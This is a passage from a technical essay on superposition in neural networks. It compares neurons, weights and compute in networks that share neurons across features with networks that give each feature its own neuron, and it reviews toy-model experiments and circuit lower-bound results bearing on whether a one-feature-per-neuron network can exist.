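| Nonzero weights | 3 million | up to 400 million | about 100 times more |
| Weights including zeros | 1 trillion | 400 million | 2,500 times fewer |
| Dense compute, in operations | 2 trillion | 800 million | 2,500 times less |
| Active compute, skipping zeros | 6 operations | at least several hundred thousand | far more |

A dedicated AND neuron has two incoming weights and one outgoing weight, so a million of them have 3 million weights. But the matrix from a million features to a million neurons has a trillion entries, nearly all of them zero. In the shared network, each connection from a feature to an AND becomes 400 weights, because it links the 20 neurons in the feature's code to the 20 in the AND's code. These weights fill almost all of a much smaller matrix.

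Sharing therefore saves neurons and dense compute, but on this task it requires more nonzero weights. All of the saving in arithmetic comes from avoiding multiplications by zero. A machine that could skip zeros without overhead would need less compute for the dedicated network than for the shared one, though current chips are bad at this. The dedicated network also needs less storage, taking about 5 megabytes as a list of connections, while the shared one takes about 400 megabytes at one byte per weight.

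A more efficient way of sharing could narrow the gap in weights, but it couldn't reverse it by much. If every weight held 16 bits and none were wasted, the minimum of 38.9 million bits would fill 2.4 million weights, in a layer of about 1,560 neurons. That layer would have far fewer neurons than one with dedicated neurons, but nearly the same number of nonzero weights.

The last row of the table is for an input that makes one listed AND true. With dedicated neurons, only one fires, and it has three nonzero weights. In the shared network, at least the 20 neurons of a code fire, each with thousands of nonzero weights. The comparison favors dedicated neurons because it leaves out the computation needed to find the one that fires. Still, it supports the suspicion of Elhage and colleagues that superposition might not be the best use of arithmetic.

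### From gates to whole circuits

The counting argument also applies to features other than ANDs. Suppose a large network with D neurons per layer has to hold T small networks, or circuits, that each have d neurons per layer and compute something different. Together the circuits have Td² weights per layer, and the large network has D². If the circuits have nothing in common and all weights have the same precision, the large network can hold at most about D²/d² circuits, because its weights have to encode every one of them. If each circuit had its own neurons, the large network could hold D/d.

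Noise lowers the limit further. One construction spreads each circuit neuron over several neurons of the large network, with any two circuits sharing at most one of them. When z circuits are active, some of their signal leaks into inactive circuits that share neurons with them, and part of it returns to the active circuits as noise in the next layer. Each inactive circuit contributes little, but there are nearly T of them. The average squared error in an active circuit grows by about zTd²/D² per layer and must stay well below 1. Keeping every circuit accurate on every input is harder and limits T to roughly D²/(z²d²), ignoring logarithmic factors.

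For example, with D = 10,000, d = 10 and z = 5, the formula allows 40,000 circuits, while dedicated neurons would allow only 1,000. Giving all 40,000 their own neurons would take 400,000 neurons per layer, 40 times as many. But as with the ANDs, sharing uses more weights. The shared network's matrix has 100 million, while the separate circuits would have only 4 million per layer in total.

When researchers set the weights of such a network by hand, they saved far less than the formula allows. Their large network had 1,000 neurons per layer. Each circuit had four neurons per layer and repeatedly rotated a two-dimensional vector by its own fixed angle. With one circuit active at a time, the formula would allow 62,500 circuits. The researchers put in 557, a little over twice the 250 that dedicated neurons could hold. With one circuit active, the circuits on average beat guessing for four of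 their five rotations, and all 557 did so for the first two. With three active, at least one circuit failed on the first rotation. Once the noise was strong enough to switch on neurons that should have stayed off, those neurons let in more noise, and the errors grew rapidly from layer to layer.

The theory predicted the errors well only while T(d/D)² was below about 0.004. At this width, that limit is reached at 250 circuits, few enough that they don't need to share neurons. Wider networks should have more room for sharing, though. If the same threshold applied with 10,000 neurons per layer, the network could hold 25,000 such circuits, where dedicated neurons could hold 2,500. The hand-coded network also had no layers for correcting errors. Adding them would probably help but would make the network deeper.

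### Whether training finds shared computation

Training may not produce the weights that someone has worked out on paper or set by hand. The main evidence on training comes from a very small test case that Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025 and that has since been disputed.

Their network has 100 inputs, each usually zero and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. It has to output the ReLU of every input using only 50 neurons. An obvious solution without superposition is to compute 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignore the rest. Ignoring an active input gives an average squared error of 1/6, so this solution averages 1/12 per active input. The trained network had a lower error and appeared to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons.

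*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) traced this advantage to a side effect of the design. The network represented its inputs as 100 random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and a direct connection carried them past the neurons to the output. Because the directions were not quite perpendicular, each output also contained a little of every other input. The neurons were therefore learning to produce ReLU(x) + Mx, where M is a matrix that mixes the inputs, and they could lower the error by fitting Mx.

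The advantage disappeared when Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, and it grew, up to a point, when they made M larger. When they continued training a network without the mixing it had learned with, its error immediately returned to that of the obvious solution. These results are strong evidence that the original network was not computing in superposition. M alone does not fully explain the results, since a network they built by hand from it reproduced the general pattern but not the full advantage. Shi and colleagues add that the curves come from single training runs without error bars.

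Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then removed the direct connection and trained on the fourth power of the error instead of its square. (Heimersheim also co-wrote the critique.) Under squared error, one output that is wrong by 1 counts as much as four outputs that are each wrong by 0.5. Under the fourth power, the four small errors together count only a quarter as much as the large one. This favours a network that gets every output slightly wrong over one that ignores half its inputs.

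With squared error, the network still computed half the functions and ignored the others. With the fourth power, it computed all 100 about equally well, and its loss was 28 times lower than the obvious solution's. All the other exponents they tried above 2, from 2.5 to 8, also spread the error evenly over the features.

They could also explain how the network worked. Each feature had a code of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. To test this, they took one feature's activations and placed them on the neurons of another feature with a code of the same length. In every case the network's strongest output was the second feature. They then built new networks from codes they had designed, using only three adjustable numbers for all the weights. The best of these had a loss 1.12 times that of the trained network. Hänni and colleagues had proposed random codes of this kind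 in theory, although for ANDs rather than ReLUs.

So training can produce computation in superposition, at least in a network with one layer and a suitable loss. Like the theoretical networks, the trained one uses fewer neurons but more weights. With dedicated neurons, the task takes 100 neurons and 200 weights, one into and one out of each neuron. The shared network has half as many neurons but around 1,100 large weights, over five times as many. It is also less accurate than dedicated neurons, which would compute every ReLU exactly. Shi and colleagues mention that its outputs rise only about 0.81 as fast as they should. The outputs stay low because this limits the interference between features.

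Language models train on a loss that depends on the probability they give to the correct next token, not on the squared error or its fourth power. The experiments don't settle which behaviour this loss encourages.

### What training does with spare neurons

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on the all-pairs task with 100 inputs, usually 1,000 neurons, and three inputs active at a time. The inputs and outputs were not in superposition, so only the neurons were scarce. The networks learned to share neurons, but differently from the theoretical construction of Hänni and colleagues, in which each neuron reads only a small fraction of the inputs. Every neuron in the trained networks read every input, with a weight of about 0.1 for three quarters of them and about −0.25 for the rest.

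To see how this can produce an AND, we can pick any two inputs and sort the neurons into four groups by the signs of their weights on those inputs. In group A both weights are 0.1, in group C both are −0.25, and groups B1 and B2 have one of each. We assume that every neuron also adds a constant of 0.05, and ignore the other inputs for now.

| Active inputs | A | B1 | B2 | C | 4 × (A + C − B1 − B2) |
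|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| first only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is the AND of the two inputs. Other active inputs add noise, but averaging over hundreds of neurons removes most of it. Newgas estimates, using several approximations, that this dense arrangement gives smaller errors than the sparse one when few inputs are active. When ten or more of the 100 inputs were active, the networks began to learn cruder solutions.

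The most important result for the argument about widening is that the network still shared neurons when it had enough to avoid sharing. One hundred inputs form 4,950 pairs, so with 4,950 neurons the network could have given every AND its own neuron and made no errors. Instead, it used the additional neurons to spread each computation more widely, which reduced the noise. Newgas attributes this partly to weight decay, a common addition to training that penalises large weights and so favours many small weights over a few large ones. The output layer alone had about 10 million weights, while the dedicated solution needs about 15,000 in total. Training penalised only the size of the weights, and only mildly, so nothing pushed the network towards using few of them.

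### Evidence from language models

Finding the AND of two features in a large model's activations would not prove that the model computes in superposition, because training may not have put the AND there and later layers may not use it. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes every pairwise AND readable, provided few features are active. Newgas saw much the same pattern of readouts after fixing the first layer at random values and training only the second.

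Signs of error correction would be more informative, because a deep network that shares neurons has to keep noise from building up. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites another study by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who disturbed the activations of large language models and found evidence of correction specific to individual features. We would expect this if the models compute in superposition over many layers. But a model that only stores its features in superposition between layers would also benefit from cleaning them up, so we can't infer from the finding how many features its neurons compute.

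## Why no impossibility theorem exists and what one would have to assume

Nobody has proved that some capable network lacks a one-feature-per-neuron equivalent, and without further assumptions the claim is false. Lookup networks and compiled gate networks reproduce any network that runs on a computer, and each of their neurons has one precise meaning. An impossibility theorem would therefore need an added condition, such as a limit on the wider network's size or a stricter definition of a feature.

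### A size limit leads to circuit lower bounds

Compiling a network into gates multiplies its size by a polynomial factor, so a theorem with a size limit could at best show that some of this growth is unavoidable. Suppose a network with a yes-or-no output, together with one input, takes N bits to write down. Current techniques cannot prove even that, for every constant C, some of these networks have no equivalent with fewer than CN two-input gates.

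Consider a function U that takes the weights of a network and an input to it, as one string of N bits, and returns the network's output. If U had a circuit of fewer than CN gates, we could fix the bits for the weights and get a circuit for any particular network. The modest theorem would therefore prove that U has no circuit of linear size. U is easy to compute, since any computer can run a network, so it belongs to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. NP also contains many problems that look much harder than U, yet nobody has proved a superlinear lower bound on circuit size for any function in NP (Chukhin, 2026, *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth for Hyperclique*).

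One can show by counting that some wide equivalents need about as many bits to specify as the original network, but not that any need more. There are at most 2^(16 billion) ways to set a billion 16-bit weights, so 16 billion bits are always enough to specify one network of a given design.

### Where threshold circuits stand in late 2026

A neuron can do more than a two-input gate, because it can weigh thousands of inputs at once. Complexity theorists study a closer model, the threshold circuit. Each gate in it outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise, so a network whose neurons each stand for one yes-or-no feature is close to a threshold circuit.

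*Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (Krishnan and Mossel, 2026) gives the exact link between threshold circuits and ReLU networks. If a threshold gate's weights and threshold are whole numbers, the weighted sum minus the threshold is a whole number z. ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z) is then 1 when z is 0 or more and 0 when z is −1 or less, so two ReLU neurons can replace one threshold gate. A proof that ReLU networks of a certain width and depth can't compute some yes-or-no function would therefore also prove that threshold circuits of half that width and the same depth can't compute it.

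Few such proofs exist. For circuits with two layers and n inputs, the best lower bound was just under n² gates for about a decade. Chen, Tal and Wang raised it to just under n^2.5 in March 2026 (*Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits*). In September 2026, Nag proved a lower bound close to n³ on the number of wires, the connections between gates (*Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM ∘ THR*). Both results concern functions in the class E^NP, which may take exponential time to compute even on a machine that can get the answer to any NP problem in one step.

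A theorem about widening would have to cover a very different kind of function, one that a capable network of moderate size already computes. For functions of n inputs that are computable in polynomial time, the two-layer bound that Chen and colleagues cite is only about n^1.5 gates. Strong bounds are missing even for three layers, according to Krishnan and Mossel, and language models have dozens. Even less has been proved for networks of sigmoid neurons, whose output varies smoothly with their input. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) proves some new bounds, but the best earlier bound it cites for one setting grows only as n^(1/4), which is 10 for 10,000 inputs.

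The natural-proofs barrier, which Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich described in the 1990s, helps explain the slow progress. Many lower-bound proofs, called natural proofs, rely on a property that a fair share of all functions have, that no function with a small circuit has, and that is quick to check from a full table of the function's values. Checking for such a property would therefore help distinguish random functions from functions with small circuits. But cryptographers have designed pseudorandom functions, which have small circuits and which no quick test should be able to tell from random ones. As Krishnan and Mossel explain, some of these can be computed by threshold circuits of constant depth. If they are secure, no natural proof can show that a function needs more than polynomially many gates in such circuits.

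Lower bounds can also come from algorithms. Ryan Williams showed that an algorithm that analyses circuits of some type only slightly faster than trying all 2ⁿ inputs yields a lower bound for that type, and Chen and colleagues obtained their record this way. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic independently found algorithms that count the solutions of a large class of logical formulas in subexponential time, contradicting two widely used hypotheses. *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (2026) derives new circuit bounds from fast counting. More may follow, but in November Chukhin still described lower bounds for general models of computation as far beyond current techniques.

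The October algorithms also removed the main support for the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture, which Adler and Shavit had linked to the resources needed to share neurons. The conjecture states that, for any fixed ε > 0, no algorithm can detect a perpendicular pair between two lists of n binary vectors in n^(2−ε) steps once the vectors have c log n digits and c is large enough. It follows from the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, one of the two hypotheses refuted in October. Refuting that hypothesis does not refute the conjecture, which is still open.

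Chukhin has since proved a version of the conjecture for constant-depth circuits of AND and OR gates. The proof doesn't carry over to neural networks, because those circuits need exponentially many gates to tell whether the number of ones in a string is odd, while threshold circuits need far fewer. In any case, the conjecture limits only how much sharing can save and has no bearing on how many neurons a network needs when each carries one feature.

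### The separation that people can already prove

Once a theorem fixes the list of features, it is easy to state a separation between networks that give each feature its own neuron and networks that share neurons among features. To compute m′ different ANDs with at most two features active, the first kind needs at least m′ neurons, since each AND is a feature with its own neuron. Adler and Shavit's construction shares neurons and has on the order of √m′ · log m′ per layer. The only difficult part is building this shared network.

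This separation is only in the number of neurons. Adler and Shavit's counting bound can't extend it to other resources, because a bound that constrains both kinds of network equally can't show that one needs more of a resource than the other.

A stronger theorem needs further assumptions. If any is missing, either a counterexample applies again or the theorem holds for an uninteresting reason.

### What counts as a feature

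The theorem needs a definition of "feature" that doesn't depend on the network. Suppose a network receives the goals scored by a home team, x, and by an away team, y, and has the neurons ReLU(x) and ReLU(y). If the features are the two scores, this network is monosemantic. A second network has one neuron for the total, ReLU(x + y), and two for the margin, ReLU(x − y) and ReLU(y − x). If the features are still the two scores, all three of its neurons are polysemantic. But if the features are the total and the margin, the second network is monosemantic and the first isn't, because x is half the sum of the total and the margin. Apart from scale and sign, the two lists of features differ by a 45° rotation.

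*The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) makes this point about two hand-built networks that sort points of the plane into quadrants. One has four first-layer neurons, which detect x > 0, x < 0, y > 0 and y < 0. The other has three, which have to mix the coordinates. Bleher calls the first network monosemantic and the second polysemantic, but adds in a footnote that the same weights could be read the opposite way in a rotated basis, and that any assignment of meaning is "necessarily ours".

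Defining features by reference to the network itself causes problems. If a neuron's feature is whatever the neuron computes, every network is monosemantic and no impossibility theorem can be true. If a feature is anything a later layer could read out, the list of features becomes far too long, because even random weights can make every pairwise AND readable. A network with one neuron per feature would then need a neuron for every AND, including the many that nothing uses.

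Human recognition is not a safe criterion either. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which researchers looked at the inputs that most strongly activated trained neurons and random directions. They found coherent patterns about as often for the random directions as for the neurons.

Some definitions of monosemanticity do not refer to neurons. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) call features monosemantic when their directions are perpendicular. The total and the margin would pass this test in both networks above. A theorem based on this definition would be about crowding and would not establish what single neurons respond to.

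The practical solution is to specify the features as part of the task. This works for lists of ANDs, where everyone agrees on the inputs and the rules. Specifying the features makes the theorem precise, but anyone who rejects the list of features can also reject the theorem.

### How many features there are and how often they occur

If the list of features may be infinite, no finite network has a neuron for each, and the theorem is trivially true. A finite list can cause the same problem if combinations count as features. Objects with ten attributes that each take ten values have 100 features if each value is a feature, and 10 billion if each full combination is a feature.

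If the list of features has a long tail, one has to assume how quickly the features in it become rarer. Suppose there are a billion features, and a network may miss one feature per hundred inputs on average. If the k-th most common feature is present on one input in k², the network only needs neurons for the 100 most common features. If it is present on one input in k, the network needs neurons for about 990 million features. The true frequencies in a language model are unknown because we don't know what its features are.

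The theorem also has to specify which features occur together, since without sparsity the small shared network may not exist. Shi and colleagues give the example of three features that share two dimensions, with directions 120° apart. When only one feature is active, a ReLU recovers all three values correctly. When all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the layer's activations are the same as when none is active, so no later layer can tell the two cases apart. This can't happen with three dedicated neurons. At the other extreme, if at most one feature is ever active, every AND is false, and a network with no neurons can give the correct output.

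### Errors and depth

A theorem that allows no error can be true solely because of digits that no computer stores. Krishnan and Mossel give an example in which a function takes n binary inputs and multiplies the square roots of certain primes, one for each input that is 1. With three inputs and the primes 2, 3 and 5, the eight possible outputs are 1, √2, √3, √5, √6, √10, √15 and √30. None of these is a sum of rational multiples of the others.

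The output of a ReLU network is a sum over the paths from its inputs to its output. A path contributes the product of its weights if its input is 1 and every neuron on it fires, and nothing otherwise. All outputs are therefore sums of the same fixed numbers, one per path, and a network of width w and depth d has only about w^d paths. To produce 2ⁿ outputs that are independent in this sense, it needs w^d to be at least about 2ⁿ. With 100 inputs, a network with 1,000 neurons per layer needs about 10 layers, and a three-layer network needs roughly 10 billion neurons per layer.

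This exponential bound does not depend on any unproven conjecture, but it no longer holds if the answer may be slightly wrong. Krishnan and Mossel show that a threshold circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can compute the first N digits of the product. Allowing too much error is just as much of a problem, because a network that always answers "no" would then count as solving the AND task.

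The same function shows why depth matters. A network with 101 layers and about two neurons in each computes it exactly. Each neuron carries the running product for one value of one input, so most people would call it monosemantic. If the theorem restricted the wider network to three layers, it would exclude this small network, and the enormous number of neurons it proved necessary would be due to the limit on depth.

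Hierarchical tasks have a similar minimum depth. Do and colleagues calculate that a balanced tree which combines P building blocks two at a time needs at least log₂(P + 1) layers, rounded up. Seven blocks need three layers, and if each neuron can combine only two blocks, extra width cannot replace a missing layer. If depth is unlimited, the compiled gate network is again a counterexample to any theorem whose size limit is large enough to allow it.

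### Whether the network must be found by training

An impossibility theorem would also have to specify which resource it limits, such as neurons or nonzero weights. Sharing neurons among features reduces the number of neurons but can require more nonzero weights, so the result could depend on which resource is limited.

An impossibility theorem also has to specify whether the wider network must only exist or whether training must be able to find it. Do and colleagues showed this difference using networks from Picbreeder, a system in which people bred images by choosing the ones they liked while an evolutionary algorithm altered the small networks that drew them. Some of these networks have neat, reusable parts. When they kept the wiring of one such network, drew new random weights and trained it by gradient descent, they recovered only part of this structure, although a neat solution for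 that wiring existed.

They also argue that extra width makes neat solutions rarer. Among all weight settings that solve a task with P building blocks in L layers of width W, they bound the share of neat ones by W!/((W − P)! · W^(P(L−1))). With three blocks and three layers, this bound falls from about 7 in 10,000 at width 10 to 1 in a million at width 100. If they are right, widening a network would make it harder for ordinary training to find a one-feature-per-neuron solution.

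The argument is rough. A neat network in their sense has most of its weights at exactly zero, and such settings have zero volume in the space of real-valued weights, so the ratio is better read as a count of wirings. For two layers, the formula doesn't shrink to zero as the width grows, contrary to what they state. They also acknowledge that training can be biased toward a rare solution.

Newgas's networks are more direct evidence that width alone is not enough, since they still shared neurons among ANDs when they had enough to give each AND its own. But a theorem about what training finds would hold only for a given loss, penalty and starting point. It would not rule out getting the wider network another way, such as building it by hand.

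### A candidate theorem about dense compute

With these assumptions in place, we can write out a theorem for networks that pay for every entry of their matrices.

Suppose a network must compute the AND of each of m′ listed pairs of features. There are m features, each in at least one pair, and at most two are active on any input. The network is a plain stack of layers, with a full matrix from each layer to the next. Every neuron depends on only one feature or one AND, and the last layer has a neuron for each AND. If the network makes no errors, one pass takes at least m · m′ operations. Networks with shared neurons need only on the order of m′ log² m′.

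Adler and Shavit's construction gives the second half. The proof of the first half is short and concerns the layer just before the answers. Suppose that layer has no neuron for feature i and none for the AND of i and j. Then its neurons take the same values when i and j are both active as when only j is, although the answer differs. So a feature without its own neuron needs a neuron for each of its ANDs. An AND involves only two features, so the layer has at least m/2 neurons. The matrix from this layer to the answers therefore has at least m · m′/2 entries, each of which takes two operations.

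For a million features and a million pairs, that is at least a trillion operations, compared with an estimated 800 million for the shared network. The theorem is therefore provable, but it depends on assuming a "plain stack". Without that assumption, we can insert a narrow linear step between two layers of neurons. This step passes on weighted sums without a ReLU, so it contains no neurons. Transformers already work somewhat like this, since the neurons in each feed-forward layer read from and write to a vector that usually has fewer entries than the layer has neurons.

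Give each of the million features a direction of length 1 in a linear step with 2,500 dimensions. A standard probability bound shows that one can choose these directions so that no two of them overlap by more than 0.15. An AND neuron adds up its readings of its two features. If both are active, the sum is at least 1.7. If at most one of them is, the sum is at most 1.45, even when another feature interferes. Two ReLU neurons can turn this gap into an exact 0 or 1:

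4 · ReLU(s − 1.45) − 4 · ReLU(s − 1.7)

Here s is the sum of the two readings. Each neuron responds to only one AND, and features overlap only in the linear step. Two million such neurons, with 2,500 incoming and 2,500 outgoing weights each, take about 20 billion operations, one-fiftieth of the minimum for a plain stack. This is still more than the estimate for the shared network, but that estimate leaves out constant factors.

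For large m′, even that advantage is bounded. The number of dimensions needed grows only with log m, so the total number of weights grows as m′ log m′, and the weights take only a few distinct values. Adler and Shavit's counting bound implies that any network with a fixed number of bits per weight needs at least on the order of m′ log m′ weights for this task. Sharing neurons can therefore reduce dense compute by at most a constant factor compared with dedicated neurons and a narrow linear step, at least when two features are active. With more active features, the directions need smaller overlaps, and the required dimension grows roughly with the square of the number of active features.

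The theorem holds for plain stacks of layers but fails for networks shaped more like transformers. The uncompressed connection between layers used the most resources in the dedicated network, but a one-feature-per-neuron network doesn't strictly need an uncompressed connection.

### A candidate theorem about nonzero weights

The corresponding statement for nonzero weights looks false.

> For most lists of m′ pairs, every one-feature-per-neuron network needs more nonzero weights than the best network with shared neurons, by a factor that grows with m′.

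A dedicated AND neuron has three nonzero weights, so 3m′ are enough. By the counting bound, any network must hold on the order of m′ log m′ bits. If each weight has at most on the order of log m′ bits of precision, its value and its position in the matrix together hold at most on the order of log m′ bits. Every network then needs at least on the order of m′ nonzero weights, so sharing can reduce their number by at most a constant factor.

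The limit on precision is essential. Adler and Shavit cite constructions that memorise Q arbitrary input-output pairs with only about √Q weights by making each weight a very long number. With m features, about m²/2 inputs have two active features, so roughly m weights could store all the answers. If the list contained half of all the pairs, dedicated neurons would need on the order of m² weights, and the candidate theorem would be true for such lists. But each weight of the shared network would have to hold about m bits, so a network with 1,000 features would need about 1,000 bits per weight, while real networks use 16 or fewer.

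Another way to get an impossibility theorem is to choose a special task and a restrictive list of features. For example, the single neuron ReLU(x₁ + … + x₁₀₀ − 1) has 101 nonzero weights. On inputs where at most two of the 100 features are active, it outputs 1 when two are active and 0 otherwise. If the only permitted features are the 100 inputs and their pairwise ANDs, a network with one feature per neuron needs a neuron for each of the 4,950 pairs. Neurons for single features can't contribute, because the output must stay at 0 when only one feature is active. This network has 14,850 nonzero weights, 147 times as many as the single neuron, and the ratio grows with the number of features.

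This is a valid theorem, and its proof involves no circuit complexity. But it depends entirely on the list of permitted features. If "two features are present" is also on the list, the original neuron is monosemantic and the network doesn't need widening. Whether the factor of 147 is real depends on whether "two features are present" counts as one feature or 4,950, and no calculation settles that.

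### Computation that may not consist of features

A more radical objection is that some computation may not break down into features at all. A network might always move a chess knight legally even though none of its neurons or directions represents the rule, because many small tendencies, none specifically about knights, add up to legal moves. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such knowledge tacit, as opposed to explicitly stored. If much of a language model works this way, even a perfect list of its features would leave out part of what it does. Shi and colleagues mention a related distinction between the weak claim that some concepts correspond to directions and the strong claim that all do, and they cite reported counterexamples to the strong claim.

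But a network on a digital computer always breaks down into steps with exact meanings, as the compiled gate network shows, so the objection must be that people wouldn't recognise the steps as concepts or couldn't understand them one at a time. Some such steps don't threaten the existence claim. For example, a counter that records how often a procedure has run describes nothing in the input, but it has a clear role, and it is a feature if intermediate results qualify as features. The weaker existence claim also doesn't require the wider network to work like the original. A different network might play chess equally well with an explicit neuron for how knights move.

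However, this reply doesn't show that such a network would be small enough to build. If good play depends on millions of weak tendencies, a version made of recognisable concepts might need a neuron for each tendency and for many combinations of them, or it might play worse. No theorem could confirm this or rule it out without a mathematical definition of a concept that people recognise, and nobody has one.

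## Experiments on small networks whose features are known

Researchers who generate a network's training data can choose the features in advance, which avoids the dispute over what counts as a feature. They can then switch on each feature in turn and record which neurons fire. The networks in these experiments are tiny and their tasks artificial, so the results may not carry over to language models. But the experiments can test whether training finds a network with one feature per neuron where one exists, and how much computation the extra neurons add.

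### Too few neurons

The earliest of these experiments is the absolute-value network of Elhage and colleagues, which has 100 inputs and 40 neurons. The inputs are weighted by importance, so that an error on one input counts 0.8 times as much as the same error on the input before it. The first 20 inputs therefore carry about 99% of the total importance. Each input needs two neurons, so the 40 neurons are just enough to handle those 20 inputs without sharing.

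Every neuron served a single input when all inputs were always active, and also when each was active 30% of the time. At 10%, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic. At 3%, a few were highly polysemantic and handled inputs of low importance, and at 0.1% all 40 neurons were highly polysemantic. Between these extremes, many neurons had one main input with a large weight and one or more others with smaller weights. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations come from its main input, so anyone who looks only at those activations will take it for monosemantic.

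A smaller network, with ten features and five neurons, went through a similar progression. Its neurons were all monosemantic when each feature was present at least half the time, and all polysemantic when each was present 8% of the time or less. For each setting, Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 networks and showed the one with the lowest error, so a typical network may not follow this pattern as closely.

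An L1 penalty on activity removes superposition from these networks but increases their error. Elhage and colleagues also trained the networks to resist adversarial changes to the input. This reduced superposition, but eliminated it only when the changes were 80% as large as the input.

Neurons were scarce in all these cases. When Elhage and colleagues gave an absolute-value network three inputs and six neurons, exactly as many as it needed, it learned to dedicate one neuron to the positive values of each input and one to the negative values.

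### 512 features and a layer of any width

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, built a network whose width they could change without changing the task. Their data has 512 features. Each is present on one input in 64, so about eight are present at once, each with a random strength between 0 and 1. The network receives 64 numbers, each a fixed random mixture of all 512 strengths, and has to recover the strengths from them. It has a single layer of ReLU neurons between the input and the output.

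To measure monosemanticity, they switched on one feature at a time at full strength and gave each neuron a score:

r = (response to the feature that activates the neuron most) ÷ (sum of its responses to all 512 features)

A neuron that responds equally to every feature scores about 0.002. One that responds to only two features, four times as strongly to one as to the other, scores 0.8. Jermyn and colleagues counted a neuron as monosemantic if it scored above 0.999.

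They then trained networks of 1,024 neurons with different learning rates, which set the size of each adjustment to the weights. The networks ended with practically the same error but worked very differently. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to most of the 512 features, and Jermyn and colleagues could not work out what those neurons did. At the highest learning rate, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the other four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999.

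This supports the weaker form of the existence claim, in which the wider network only has to score as well as the narrower one. It also shows that minimising the error would not by itself favour either kind of network. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that no path of equal error connects the two kinds, because otherwise the networks should have kept changing after the error levelled off.

A dedicated neuron in these networks filters out weak evidence for its feature. Its weights pick out the mixture that belongs to the feature, and a negative bias cancels small totals, which usually come from other features. In one network, the dedicated neurons stayed inactive until their feature reached a strength of about 0.4. Some features had a second neuron, which changed the slope of the output at a strength of about 0.8, where the feature is almost certainly present. This made the estimate more accurate.

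Testing features one at a time makes these neurons look more selective than they are when several features are present. A score of 1 means only that no other single feature can make the neuron fire. Two random directions in 64 dimensions typically overlap by about one eighth, so eight features together shift a neuron's reading by about 0.2 up or down. By this rough estimate, combinations of other features push a neuron past 0.4 on 2 or 3% of inputs, while its own feature is present on only 1.6%. These false responses are mostly weak.

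### Starting with silent neurons

In the trained networks, monosemantic neurons had negative biases and polysemantic neurons had positive ones. Jermyn and colleagues used this to steer training by subtracting 1 from every bias before it began. The other contributions to a neuron's total were only about one eighth in size at that point, so no neuron fired and the network couldn't learn. A weak pull then moved the biases slowly towards zero until some neurons started to fire and learning began. Halfway through training they removed the pull, so that the final network minimised only the original loss.

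With this method, networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested, with about the same error as before. The starting value made little difference as long as it was below about −1/8. The best network trained with an L1 penalty did about equally well, but the penalty's strength needs tuning, since too much raises the error and too little leaves polysemantic neurons.

The negative-bias method needs tuning too. If the biases rise too quickly, they pass through the useful range before the network has learned its features. This happened when features were very rare and on a harder task that required the network to output absolute values. On the harder task, starting with negative biases was not enough without slowing their rise or increasing the learning rate. The more monosemantic networks had lower errors on that task, though.

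Even the cleanest networks kept some polysemantic neurons, roughly one for each number in the input (33 for 32 numbers, 65 for 64, and 130 for 128). Jermyn and colleagues found that these neurons together add a little to every output, in proportion to how strongly its feature seems to be present. This reduces the error because a feature with a weak signal may still be present, so the best guess is slightly above zero.

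The neurons in this group copy the input to the output. The input contains only 64 independent numbers, so the copy can return on average 64/512, or 0.125, of each feature's strength. The measured shares were between 0.09 and 0.16. More neurons of this kind would add nothing, which explains the size of the group. Their positive biases keep them mostly in the range where a ReLU passes its input through unchanged, so a direct linear connection from input to output could presumably replace them, leaving only dedicated neurons in the layer.

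### How width and crowding change the result

As Jermyn and colleagues widened the layer, the error fell until there were more neurons than features, then hardly improved. Adding neurons beyond that point mainly increased the number of monosemantic ones. The researchers also compared normally initialized networks with networks whose biases started negative, which became more monosemantic. The errors were indistinguishable from 16 to 128 neurons. The more monosemantic networks did slightly worse from 256 to 512 neurons and better above 512.

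This pattern fits the view that networks make features share neurons when they have too few neurons. It doesn't give a value for k, the factor in the 2022 argument by which a monosemantic network must be wider to perform as well as one that uses superposition. Estimating k would require a narrow network that performs as well as the wide one, and the narrow networks here all had higher errors.

Increasing the number of features present at once had a much larger effect. Neurons began to turn polysemantic when about 16 features were present, a quarter of the number of input values, and almost no monosemantic neurons remained at about 128. This happened because the 64 input values mix the features together. A few feature strengths can be recovered from them, but once the number of features present approaches 64, many different combinations fit the same input, and adding neurons can't supply the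 missing information.

Rare features thus made neurons polysemantic in the experiments of Elhage and colleagues and monosemantic in those of Jermyn and colleagues. The two results are compatible because the networks had different numbers of neurons relative to features. In the network with 40 neurons for 100 inputs, rarity meant that features could share neurons with little error. Sharing was unnecessary with 1,024 neurons for 512 features, and rarity made the features easier to tell apart.

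Jermyn and colleagues also saw a gradual shift between the two kinds of network, with no sign of a sharp transition. This weakens the part of the 2022 argument that relied on sharp transitions as evidence that polysemanticity can disappear completely.

### Sharing by accident

Low learning rates produced polysemantic neurons even in networks with twice as many neurons as features. One possible cause is chance. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, argue that random starting weights can assign two features to the same neuron and that training then makes the overlap permanent. They call the result incidental polysemanticity.

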